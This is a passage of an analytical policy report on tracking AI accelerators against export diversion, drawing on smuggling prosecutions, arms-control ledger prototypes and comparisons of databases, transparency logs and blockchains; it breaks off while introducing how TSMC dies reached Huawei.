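The smuggling scheme targeted by Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Texas announced in December 2025, began with sales inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Much of that hardware may never have left the supplier. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against another defendant, reports that a Houston company matching Hao Global's description made at least $60 million in purchases from the main supplier.

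In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 boards, each with room for up to eight H100s, for $10.8 million. The Wire China identified the supplier as Lenovo and found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. The boards flew from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

A plain ledger would probably have been enough to raise questions about this order. Lenovo and Hao Global would have signed for the boards in November 2024. Unless Hsu invented a cooperative customer, nobody would have signed as the American end user or recorded an installation. By February 2025, up to 480 GPUs would have had overdue entries while still registered to a shell company with no apparent use for them. The registry's operator could have found them by searching for late entries, without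 testing any hardware.

The search would not have uncovered the scheme before investigators did, because BIS detained Hao Global's next shipment in Atlanta that same month. It might still have helped Lenovo. According to Fox's complaint, the Houston company arranged to collect more GPUs from the supplier on 14 March. If the supplier had seen that an earlier order was unaccounted for, it would have had good reason to refuse, unless investigators wanted the sale to go ahead so they could follow the goods.

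After the Atlanta detention, the GPUs went to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that people working for Fanyue Gong replaced NVIDIA's labels with the brand name "SANDKYAN", which appears to be fictitious. According to Fox, an undercover agent saw two workers relabelling GPUs in New Jersey on 12 May 2025. One told the agent that the relabelling was for "export purposes". Gong pleaded not guilty, as did Benlin Yuan, whom Fox accused in a complaint of helping the smugglers recover detained GPUs.

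Export papers described similar shipments as adapters that needed no licence and were going to Canada. Some of these papers named a Colorado company as the exporter, but nobody at its address, a shared office, had heard of it. A registry would not have stopped these shipments at the border, because a customs officer would have to recognise the goods as chips before looking them up. The false exporter would not have had to register either, since it claimed to be selling adapters. The registry could have revealed the missing GPUs only later, when installations were overdue or pings went unanswered.

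Even that would have required the registry to cover domestic sales. The Chip Security Act applies to chips that companies export or move abroad, and Lenovo described its deal with Hao Global as a standard domestic sale. If the registry had the same scope as the act, a buyer could avoid its checks by claiming the chips would stay in the United States.

The registry would have been most useful after agents had the goods. They detained equipment worth about $30.3 million, including 91 H200 boards with eight GPUs each. They could not identify the part or model of another 23 boards because someone had altered the labels. The only paperwork in the warehouse that showed where the goods came from was one invoice and two bills of lading. The invoice listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200 GPUs and Australia as their destination. The bills of lading listed a Massachusetts retailer as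 the seller.

With device keys, the agents could have ignored the labels, switched on the 91 boards, challenged all 728 GPUs and looked up who had last signed for each one. If the Australian company had signed for GPUs that were now in New Jersey, it would have had to explain how they got there. The results would also have shown whether most of the GPUs came from one careless seller or from many. A plain ledger would have been less useful, because the agents would have had to rely on serial numbers that someone had covered or removed. In either case, investigators first had to find the warehouse, which they did after receiving information about it two days before the undercover visit.

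### Earthmade's customers in Malaysia and Singapore

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. A three-count indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

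The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order from the indictment. Lui allegedly bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, and a packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. Lui and others are also accused of giving manufacturers false papers naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

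Whether a plain ledger would have flagged these 27 servers depends on who the Malaysian customer was. If Lui had used a real company's name without its knowledge, the second signature would have been missing, and the registry could have flagged the servers within weeks. If the customer was a front company, it could have signed on the day of delivery, leaving no missing signature to flag.

Hsu named a Thai AI company as the end user of a later order, which raises the same question. In another case, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that the defendants sought chips worth millions of dollars from a California company, intending to ship them through Thailand to China. A sensible registry would require the named user's signature before a shipment leaves, so that a false name would delay the goods instead of producing an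 alert after they had gone.

Device keys alone would have helped with the Malaysian order only if an inspector had tried to visit the 27 servers. Location checks would have helped even with a front company as the customer. If the servers had gone straight to China, none could have responded quickly enough to pass as being in Kuala Lumpur, and all 27 would have been overdue for a successful check within 90 days. By comparison, Lui was arrested roughly two years after the last alleged shipments. The Malaysian official who received the email could also have compared it with the registry and immediately seen the discrepancy.

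The payments were another warning sign. Prosecutors say that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies normally charge to move servers rather than pay for them. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China, while telling Lenovo that the users were in the United States and Thailand.

Payments also feature in a Florida case described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Four people allegedly sent GPUs to China through a front company called Janford Realtor. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that vendors received wire transfers from China. None of the registry designs described earlier records who paid for a chip. Adding the payer's name to each chip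 transfer would take little effort, and it would let an auditor look for sales in which the payer had no obvious connection to the declared user.

Maruccia reports that after the Florida charges, an NVIDIA spokesman told reporters that the company's export control system tracks all GPU transactions, including second-hand sales. That claim is hard to reconcile with federal agents having to use discarded packaging to work out where a warehouse full of GPUs came from. NVIDIA may have meant that it reviews the sales it learns about.

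### Small shipments and a large importer

Some evidence of diversion comes from outside prosecutions. C4ADS (2026) used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. That is slightly less than the price of one of Earthmade's H100 servers, so a typical shipment may have been a single machine.

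These shipments would have been unusually easy for a plain ledger to catch, because C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly. The registry would have listed each server under an owner in Vietnam, India or Malaysia, while a customs declaration showed it leaving for Hong Kong or China. If customs agencies had shared their declarations promptly, the registry's operator could have noticed the contradiction within days. The operator would have needed serial numbers on the declarations to match a shipment to an entry with certainty, but the exporter's name alone would have narrowed the search.

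C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through uncredentialed companies. A plain ledger would not have included these final sales, because the sellers had no reason to report them. If a purchase record included a serial number, an investigator could have traced the chip to its last declared holder outside China. With a world stock of 20 million chips, inspectors would need about 1.07 million random checks for a 95% chance of discovering that even one of the 56 was missing. Pings are better suited to such small losses because they check every chip.

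The largest company in the C4ADS analysis is Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that imported $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed is already under US scrutiny and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Even if confirmed, those ties would not show that any chip had been diverted.

A plain ledger would list Megaspeed's declared holdings, which an auditor could compare with its data-centre capacity. At the price of Earthmade's servers, $4.6 billion would buy about 16,000 machines, whose GPUs would need roughly 90 megawatts. Device-key and location checks could show whether the chips were present and in the right country. If Megaspeed had kept all its chips, it could use these checks to prove it. But the checks could not show who ultimately controlled Megaspeed or who rented its machines.

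### How each version would have performed

The entries in this table assume that every company had to take part and that someone acted on the alerts.

| Scheme | Legal status | Plain ledger | With device-key checks | With device-key and location checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1's Super Micro servers | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw and Chang only charged | Transfers look complete, but the total exceeds any proven capacity | An inspection exposes the replicas in August 2025 | Missing replies from early deliveries could prompt an inspection before the shipments of April and May 2025 |
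| Hao Global's first order | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty | Probably an overdue signature or installation by February 2025 | Little gain without a site to inspect | Missing replies by February 2025, even if a false customer signs |
| Relabelled GPUs around New York | Gong and Yuan only charged | Little help with tracing once the labels have gone | Agents can trace working GPUs to the last signer | Missing replies may start an investigation sooner |
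| Earthmade's 27 servers | Lui only charged | A missing signature, unless the customer is a front | Exposed only if someone inspects | Missing replies within 90 days |
| C4ADS's 50 shipments | Findings from trade data | Customs declarations contradict the registry | Helps only if someone intercepts the goods | Missing replies even without customs data |
| Megaspeed's imports | Questions about ownership, not a finding of diversion | Shows total holdings, but not who controls them | Confirms which chips are present | Confirms the country, but not the owner or the users |

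Location checks make the most difference overall, but a plain ledger could also have given reason to question Hao Global, the 50 shipments and perhaps Earthmade. In each case, someone might have had to leave an entry blank or contradict an official document. Device keys help mainly when someone has a machine to test, during an inspection or after a seizure.

### Buyers who sign every entry

Company-1 is the hardest kind of buyer for a registry to deal with. It was a real company in a country where the sale looked lawful, and it was willing to vouch for every server. A more careful company might also have kept its orders within the capacity of a real data centre, leaving no missing signature or suspicious total in a plain ledger. The success of device-key checks would have depended on when an inspector came, and location checks would have detected the loss only after the servers had gone.

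The $510 million worth of servers allegedly left over about three weeks, or roughly $170 million a week. At that rate, a buyer could divert about $2.2 billion worth in the 90 days before the first deadline, close to everything Company-1 bought in two years.

Limiting how many unverified chips a buyer may hold would probably work better than shortening the deadline, which would also produce more false alarms. A new customer might receive $20 million worth of servers, and the next delivery would wait until checks confirmed that those servers were in the declared country. The customer could still divert the first delivery, or move verified chips later, but could not build up billions of dollars' worth of unverified stock. Established companies with a record of successful checks could have higher limits, because large data centres often need thousands of servers before they open.

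BIS would have to impose such a limit through licences or regulations, and someone other than the seller would have to enforce it. In the Super Micro case, the compliance team's holds allegedly failed because senior people at the company worked to remove them. A registry that sent its alerts only to the manufacturer would have had the same weakness.

Signed entries would also help prosecutors, but they would probably be more useful for detecting diversion early. Prosecutors in these cases already had emails, bank records, chat messages and video. They have had more trouble reaching everyone involved, and Chang is still at large. Punishment can also be light. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China. Stopping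 further deliveries is therefore a safer strategy than relying on punishment.

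## Does the registry need a blockchain?

In the known smuggling cases, missing signatures, overdue installations and unanswered pings would have triggered a registry's alerts, and an ordinary database could have raised the same alerts. A blockchain instead guards against someone changing, hiding or backdating records after companies have submitted them. A bribed official might delete an overdue entry, or an intruder might mark 100 missing servers as destroyed. People who allegedly forged leases and moved serial-number stickers would probably have tried to tamper with a registry too. The risk deserves attention, but a blockchain is only one of several ways to reduce it.

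### Four ways to keep the records

In the simplest design, companies would send signed records to a government database. BIS would run it, control who can read it, keep backups and audit its own staff. The registry that Convergence Analysis proposed in 2024 would work roughly like this.

The signatures already expose some tampering. If someone at BIS changed the delivery date of unit 7F31, the signatures of packager P and board maker B would no longer match the record, and BIS could not produce new ones without the companies' secret keys. But someone with administrator access could still delete the whole record, or claim that the record arrived a month earlier than it did. The other three designs are meant to expose changes like these.

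A transparency log is an append-only log run by one operator, whose consistency outsiders can check. The operator arranges the events in a Merkle tree, as in the anchored design described earlier, and signs each new root. It then sends the root to several independent witnesses, such as universities, auditing firms or the export-control agencies of allied countries. Each witness keeps the last root it signed and asks the operator for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree contains every entry of the old one in the same order. If the proof is correct, the witness signs the new root. Users of the registry ignore any root that too few witnesses have signed.

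A permissioned ledger accepts a new entry only when enough of the members' computers agree on it. In the anchored design, the operator publishes its roots on a public blockchain instead of sending them to witnesses.

| Test | Government database | Transparency log with witnesses | Permissioned ledger | Private records anchored to a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | The agency, from companies' signed reports | One operator, from companies' signed reports | Approved members, by agreement | One operator, from companies' signed reports |
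| Who can alter or withhold | Agency administrators or an intruder | The operator can withhold records, but needs dishonest witnesses to alter old ones unnoticed | A large enough group of members | The operator can withhold records, and can alter a batch until it publishes the root |
| Who can detect alteration | The agency's auditors, and companies that kept signed receipts | The witnesses, and anyone who kept an old root | Every member with a copy | Anyone with a record and its inclusion proof |
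| Confidentiality | The agency can read everything | The operator can read everything, while witnesses need only hashes | Members may see one another's records unless the software separates or encrypts them | The operator can read everything, while the public sees roots and their timing |
| Correction of errors | The agency can overwrite the entry or add a new one | The operator adds a correction and the original stays | Members agree on a correction and the original stays | The operator adds a correction and the original stays |
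| Legal responsibility | The agency | The operator | Shared, under a contract or treaty | The operator for the records, and nobody in particular for the blockchain |
| Cost | Lowest | Slightly higher, for the witnesses | Highest, since every member runs a server and takes part in governance | Slightly higher, for transaction fees |

The cost row is a rough ranking. An operator that anchored a root every hour would make 8,760 blockchain transactions a year, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed fee of $1 each. A permissioned ledger costs more mainly because people have to run it. Its members must install updates together and agree on whom to admit, whom to expel and how to resolve disagreements about entries.

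A registry built on any of the four designs will contain honest mistakes, such as a clerk typing 7F13 for 7F31. An administrator can fix an incorrect number quickly by overwriting it in a database, but this also removes the evidence if someone falsified the number deliberately. Even a single agency whose registry no other organisation has to trust therefore has a good reason to use an append-only record.

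Keeping records secret from other participants makes it hard to stop the operator from withholding them. An auditor who cannot obtain a batch of records learns almost nothing from its root, whether the root is on a public blockchain or signed by ten witnesses. Members of a permissioned ledger who hold complete, readable copies avoid this problem, but they can also read their competitors' sales. Encrypting the records prevents that, but members then depend again on whoever has the key.

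### Wüst and Gervais's test

Wüst and Gervais (2017), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, offer a flow chart for deciding whether a blockchain suits a particular task. It has six questions:

1. Does anyone need to store data? If not, there is no use for a database of any kind.
2. Is there more than one writer? A single writer should use an ordinary database, which is faster.
3. Is there a trusted third party that is always online? If so, the others can leave the writing to it, and they do not need a blockchain.
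4. Are all the writers known? If not, a public blockchain that anyone may join is suitable.
5. Do all the writers trust one another? If so, a database that they can all write to is probably best.
6. Does the public need to verify the records? The answer decides whether outsiders may read the permissioned ledger that the writers should use.

For a registry under US export law, the chart's third question leads to a database, because BIS could be the trusted third party. Exporters already have to report to BIS and accept its decisions. A cloud company in Malaysia might trust BIS less than an American exporter does, but it would still need the agency's permission to receive the chips.

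An international registry might have no such third party. Its writers would all be known, because governments would have to admit them, but they would not trust one another. The chart then leads to a permissioned ledger, probably a private one because the records are sensitive. It never leads to an open public blockchain for chip records, because the fourth question rules that out whenever participants have to enrol.

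Wüst and Gervais define a writer as a participant that helps to extend the chain, and count a company that only submits transactions as a reader. By that definition, a chip registry has many writers if its designer chooses a permissioned ledger and one if the designer chooses a database. The answer to the test's second question therefore depends partly on the choice the test is meant to guide. The test also treats a third party as either trusted or not, so it has no place for a transparency log, in which people rely on the operator to keep the service running without trusting it to leave old entries unchanged. It doesn't cover anchoring either, where the public blockchain holds only a dated hash.

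Wüst and Gervais also applied the test to supply chains and were sceptical. An employee, or a machine that one company controls, usually has to record that goods have arrived. That company can enter false data even on a blockchain, so the others have to trust it, and if they can, a shared database is enough. They add that a secure technical link between the goods and the record might change this. Skuchain, which supplies blockchain software for supply chains, told them that a single source of truth would be enough for most of its features.

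This argument is a little too quick, because a company may report a delivery honestly in March and want to change the entry in December, when investigators call. A record that nobody can quietly change is useful against that company even though its own employees made the original entry. Device keys and pings also provide part of the secure link that Wüst and Gervais had in mind. These points support an append-only record, but they do not show that many computers need to agree on every entry.

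Gerard (2018), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, draws the same distinction more bluntly. Gerard thinks that append-only ledgers with cryptographic protection deserve wider use, but that distributing them is mostly unnecessary because real projects almost always have a central administrator. A registry run by BIS would have one, but a registry that has to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments might not.

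### Rivals with no common record keeper

A blockchain makes most sense when the participants need a shared list and none of them will let another keep it. Shavit's chip-owner directory, for example, was meant to support an agreement between governments on limits to AI training. If the United States ran that directory, China would have reason to fear that American officials could delete Chinese entries, add false ones to justify an accusation, or refuse to record a correction. The United States would have the same fears about a Chinese operator.

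The operator could also show different lists to different governments. Wüst and Gervais point out that observers of a centralised system may see entirely different contents and have no way to find out. With a blockchain, each government could run its own computer, hold a full copy of the registry and reject any entry that broke the rules. Each would keep its copy if the agreement collapsed. Competing companies have a milder version of the same problem, since AMD would be unlikely to want NVIDIA to run a registry of AMD's customers.

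Researchers made this case for weapons before anyone made it for chips. In the Stanley Center's reporting on blockchain proposals in nuclear policy, Cindy Vestergaard, then at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said, "No one trusts each other in nuclear diplomacy." *Blockchain Technology* (2022), from GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, calls blockchain an unprecedented opportunity for conventional arms control, partly because it could help treaty members monitor supplies of weapons and ammunition.

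The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* accepts that rivals may struggle to find an auditor they all trust, but it does not conclude that a blockchain is necessary. It presents checks built into the hardware as an attractive option in that situation. Since these would take years to deploy, it suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails. A transparency log would be one such audit trail.

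Rivals also accept common record keepers more often than the argument assumes. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) explains that all 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the United States and China, must declare their trade in certain chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An international body could collect similar declarations for chips if governments agreed to create one, though that might take many years.

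### How much witnesses can replace

If governments did agree on an operator but did not fully trust it, witnesses could provide most of the protection of a blockchain, and it is possible to calculate how much.

Let *n* be the number of witnesses and *k* the number of signatures that a root needs. To maintain two conflicting versions of the log, the operator must collect *k* signatures for each, or 2*k* in total. An honest witness signs only one version, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must cheat by signing both. Witnesses can also stop the registry from publishing anything if *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse to sign.

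A registry could have nine witnesses, with the United States, China and a group of other countries each choosing three. If a root needs seven signatures, no single bloc could help the operator keep two versions of the registry, because at least five witnesses would have to sign both. But any bloc could halt the registry by refusing to sign, because only six witnesses would be left. If a root needs six signatures, one bloc can no longer halt the registry, but its three witnesses are enough to help the operator keep two versions. Adding a tenth, neutral witness and requiring seven signatures prevents any single bloc from doing either, since each would take four witnesses.

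A permissioned ledger has the same limits. Wüst and Gervais give PBFT as an example of how such ledgers reach agreement, and it also needs ten computers to withstand three dishonest ones. Ten governments running a permissioned ledger would therefore get about the same protection against rewriting as ten witnesses to a log, but each government would have to process every entry instead of checking one short proof an hour.

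The permissioned ledger does have an advantage when someone tries to keep an entry out. A log's operator could ignore a Chinese company's report, and the witnesses would not notice, because they check only that old entries remain. In a permissioned ledger, another member could submit the report. To reduce this problem, a log's operator can give each company a signed receipt, promising to include its report within, say, a day. If the entry was still missing after that, the receipt would prove misconduct. If the operator refused to issue a receipt, the company could send its report through a witness, who could vouch that the operator had received it.

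Governments could also avoid having a single operator if each ran a log of the chips under its own jurisdiction and acted as a witness to the others' logs. No government would then depend on a rival to record its entries, but investigators would have to follow a chip from one log to the next when it crossed a border.

Transparency logs are well established outside the chip industry. Certificate Transparency uses them to publish the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that wrongly issued ones can be detected. Arcieri notes in *On the dangers of a blockchain monoculture* that Certificate Transparency has many of the properties of the Bitcoin blockchain without being a blockchain.

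Anchoring can replace some of what witnesses do. If the rules allow one root per hour from one known address on a public blockchain, everyone sees the same root without the operator having to recruit anybody. That could be useful at the start, when few organisations are willing to act as witnesses. But a public blockchain accepts whatever root the operator sends, including one that drops old entries, which a witness would refuse to sign. So somebody still has to request and check the consistency proofs.

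### Getting competitors and governments to join

TradeLens is the best-known attempt to get competitors onto one ledger. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, and IBM announced it in 2018. It tracked containers and handled their documents, and IBM (2018) marketed it as a way for the many parties to a shipment to work together. It was a permissioned ledger, so only approved participants could see the data.

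On 29 November 2022, Maersk and IBM announced that they were closing TradeLens. Rotem Hershko, Maersk's head of business platforms, said that the companies had built a viable platform but that "the need for full global industry collaboration has not been achieved" (FreightWaves, *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*). TradeLens had therefore not become commercially viable. The partners planned to take it offline by the end of March 2023 (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2022, *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform*).

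TradeLens had at least five large carriers and still did not earn enough to continue, so the explanation often given for its closure, that too few carriers joined, needs qualifying. MSC and CMA CGM, two of Maersk's largest competitors, completed their integration in 2020 and agreed to help validate entries on the blockchain, according to IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020). Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express followed, as IBM announced in *Hapag Lloyd and Ocean Network Express Complete TradeLens Integration* (2021).

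TradeLens's ownership may have slowed it down. In *The closure of TradeLens*, published in the Port of Barcelona's magazine PierNext, the head of a logistics start-up said the main doubt from the beginning was whether Maersk could get other shipping companies to take part, which took a long time. Competitors could validate entries, but Maersk had still co-developed the platform. After the closure, Maersk said it would continue to digitise trade by other means.

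A chip registry could avoid part of this problem, because governments can require companies to join. For example, the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies to exchange electronic records as medicines change hands, but lets them choose the technology. *Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, lists MediLedger, a pharmaceutical network that uses a blockchain, as a system in operation. This is evidence that a blockchain can support compulsory tracing, but not that the industry needed one, since companies would have the same legal duty to keep records if they used ordinary databases.

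Adoption is harder to compel across borders, and the OPCW's experience with ordinary software suggests that voluntary adoption can be slow. In 2020 the OPCW began introducing a new program for preparing declarations. Vestergaard and colleagues report that by the end of 2024, 39 national authorities had used it for their 2023 declarations, while 14 still used its predecessor. They attribute the delay to the time national cybersecurity agencies take to review new software. These governments had already accepted the OPCW as a record keeper and were only changing the program they used to report to it.

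### Prototypes for nuclear and chemical materials

The Stimson Center helped develop several ledgers for materials that governments already regulate. The first, SLAFKA, began in 2019 as a partnership with the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, and the University of New South Wales. The Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* (DLT stands for distributed ledger technology) describes SLAFKA as a permissioned blockchain modelled on STUK's database of nuclear material. Nuclear facilities used it to record the shipment and receipt of batches of material.

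A chip registry could copy SLAFKA's approach to confidentiality. According to Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA*, each facility could see only material that it held or was about to receive, while the regulator could see everything. Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial* explains that only the regulator could mark an entry as verified, after physically inspecting the material's location and composition. This separates what a company claims from what an inspector has checked, which would have helped in the Super Micro case if the inspectors had also challenged the device keys.

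The prototype was a small-scale demonstration, designed to let STUK and the facilities try the technology without exposing real data, according to Stimson Center's *Safeguards Program Attends SLAFKA project kick-off*. Nuclear Engineering International's later *Audits and the waste data trail* credits it with showing that a ledger can track and reconcile nuclear accounts almost in real time. But STUK was already an accepted authority with a working database, so a blockchain would have been inadvisable under Wüst and Gervais's third question. Even in SLAFKA, everyone still relied on STUK to say which entries were true.

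*The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration that put the nuclear accounts of two states on one permissioned blockchain, together with national and international regulators, and tracked a supply of nuclear fuel between the states. A common ledger is more useful in this setting because the two governments have no shared national regulator, though this scenario was also simulated.

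The chemical project, MATCH, ran from 2021 to 2025 with Canadian government funding and dealt with mismatches in trade declarations. Governments report each year how much of certain dual-use chemicals they exported and imported, and the OPCW compares the exporters' figures with the importers'. In 2023, 75% of declared transfers above the reporting threshold showed a discrepancy, up from 66% in 2017. Any discrepancy could conceal a diversion, but Vestergaard and colleagues found many innocent causes, such as misplaced decimal points, mistyped chemical numbers, and permits for shipments that companies later cancelled.

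A small error rate can produce a figure that high because governments report annual totals. If each shipment has a 1% chance of an error and a total combines 138 shipments, the chance that at least one error affects the total is 1 − 0.99^138, or 75%. If a registry recorded each chip transfer separately, officials could locate the error instead of learning only that two totals differ. In the earlier example, though, 5 million accelerators a year with five transfers each, including one resale, produce 25 million transfers. If 1% of those contained a clerical mistake, officials would still face 250,000 mismatches a year.

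MATCH reduced this burden by showing a discrepancy to the exporter and importer before their governments saw it. Either company could then add a corrected figure, while the original stayed in the record. The software also converted units. Testers suggested prompts to remind companies to report where the goods physically went, because some had reported the location of the buyer or the payment instead. Chip sellers that invoice a distributor could easily make the same mistake.

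The first version used a permissioned blockchain and covered five fictional countries, six companies and four chemicals. The second covered 49 chemicals and replaced the blockchain with a transparency log from the company DataTrails. Vestergaard and colleagues say that the log detects tampering even by DataTrails, avoids the complexity of blockchain programs, and can handle hundreds of transactions a second, while a blockchain might handle tens. A chip registry without pings needs to handle only about two transactions a second, so the extra speed would matter little, but the simplicity would probably help. Vestergaard had said that governments' lack of trust in each other was a reason for interest in blockchain, so her team's switch to a log is quite strong evidence that a log can serve the same purpose.

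Twelve national authorities, the OPCW, two industry organisations and a civil society group tested the second version for a total of 362 hours. They used fictional data, so the trial is better evidence of how easy the system is to use than of how well it resists attack. The authorities worried about cybersecurity, costs and "verification creep", in which regulators would gradually see more commercial detail than the treaty allows. Some said they might have to change their laws to use software from a third party, and many said it would be easier if the system came from the OPCW, a central operator they already knew.

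By May 2025, the Stimson Center was estimating the cost of a follow-on exercise with three or four national authorities. Vestergaard and colleagues do not claim that the system would catch smugglers. One critic objected that, even if every country took part, the system would be "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books". They reply that authorities cannot pick out a suspicious shipment from among honest mistakes. The same is true of chips, unless the buyer and seller collude.

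### When members are paid to exaggerate

The company io.net came closer than any of these projects to running a live registry of GPUs. It rents out computing power from many independent owners' GPUs and uses the public blockchain Solana. In 2024, owners expected the company to give participants free tokens, so anyone who appeared to contribute more GPUs could hope for a larger share.

Reported numbers rose accordingly. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes io.net, a network that had recently reported more than half a million nodes, or connected machines. After testing them, io.net counted 120,000 as verified. Its founder, Ahmad Shadid, admitted that people had manipulated this number too, and put the final figure at about 12,000 real, active GPUs. If Shadid's final figure is right, about nine-tenths of the machines that had passed the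 first tests were not real, active GPUs. That figure comes from the company, whose numbers others had found hard to verify.

The cheats used virtual GPUs (software that imitates the hardware) and leaked user identities, which let them display false machines on the project's website. In one surge, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The cheats exploited a weakness in how io.net decided whether a machine was real, which is the oracle problem described earlier. They did not need to break the Solana blockchain.

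A company that diverts chips similarly wants the registry to list machines that are no longer there. The registry would not pay it in tokens, but the delivery limits suggested earlier would create a comparable reward, because a buyer could receive more chips once the previous ones had passed their checks. If those checks were as weak as io.net's first tests, a buyer could pass them by faking GPUs and then be allowed to buy more chips.

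The company's documentation page *Proof of Work* now describes puzzles that each device must regularly solve to show that it is real and as fast as its owner claims. This should make it expensive to pass off an ordinary computer as a powerful GPU. But any sufficiently fast GPU could solve the puzzles, so BIS would still need device keys and pings for export control.

### NIST's separate, linked records

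The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which like BIS is part of the Commerce Department, has gradually stopped treating blockchain as central to tracing manufactured goods. In a 2022 study, NIST presented blockchain and related technologies as a way to share information that others could not secretly change. It then planned a demonstration of what blockchain-related technologies could do for manufacturers (NIST, 2023). By July 2025, *Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) had generalised this work into a framework that does not depend on any particular technology.

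*Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, describes a chain of records that needs no central repository. NIST published the final version of its traceability meta-framework on 9 September 2026. It was still reviewing the accompanying reference software that month, according to *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, so the framework is not yet a system that a chip company could install.

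In the 2025 draft, each industry keeps its own repositories and decides who may read them. When a company makes, assembles, ships, receives or installs a product, it writes a record that links to the previous one. The link contains the earlier record's identifier, its hash, and the information needed to look it up. In one example, a chip maker sells a part to a manufacturer of control equipment, which sells the equipment to an operator of critical infrastructure. The operator can follow the links back to the chip maker, and the hashes show whether anyone has changed a record in the chain.

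This could appeal to companies that do not want to put their sales in one database. But the links lead from a product back to its origin, and export control mostly requires tracing products forward. An official tracing unit 7F31 beyond the board maker would have to find a later record that linked to the board maker's, perhaps in a repository in another country. If the receiver had written no record, the search would find nothing. According to the draft, tracing forward raises particular privacy risks, because a product's identifier may lead to the people who use it.

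Separate repositories also make records easier to lose. If a reseller closes and its repository goes offline, links to a missing record still contain its hash, but nobody can recover the record from that. Pease and colleagues acknowledge that the framework depends on honest contributors and reliable repositories. For chips, BIS could require a copy of each transfer record as a condition of the export licence, which would bring back a central database for the records that matter most.

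### Where the failures came from

None of these projects' problems came from someone rewriting a ledger. TradeLens failed commercially because it lacked the industry-wide cooperation it needed. The false GPU counts at io.net came from a reward for exaggeration and tests that were too easy to pass. The chemical discrepancies that led to MATCH existed before any ledger, and most of the causes that national authorities described were mistakes or differences between national rules. The clearest drawback of a blockchain itself was complexity, which was one reason MATCH adopted a log.

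The absence of ledger failures in the SLAFKA and MATCH prototypes does not show that an ordinary database would be safe enough for a chip registry. The prototypes held no real data, so nobody had anything to gain by attacking them. A chip registry would contain records that could send people to prison, which would give some people a reason to tamper with it.

For a registry under US law, the sensible choice is a BIS database that is also a transparency log, with several witnesses, including at least one foreign government agency. Anchoring the roots would cost little and would reassure companies that distrust the witnesses. A permissioned ledger is worth its extra cost if several governments want to share a registry and none will let another government or an international body decide which entries to accept. The governments would first have to agree on who may join, what each member may read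 and who pays, which took TradeLens years even among companies in the same business.

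## Can a ledger expose a dishonest or deceived chip maker?

Witnesses and blockchains protect entries only after someone has written them. The first entries for any accelerator come from the foundry, and every later record builds on them. A customer may lie to an honest foundry about what it is ordering and for whom, which appears to have happened to TSMC on a very large scale. A foundry could also lie about its own output. No well-known case of this involves AI chips, but a registry meant to support an agreement between rival governments would have to account for that possibility.

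### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The Chinese technology company Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, so exporters need a licence to supply it. TSMC says it has delivered nothing to Huawei since September 2020, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

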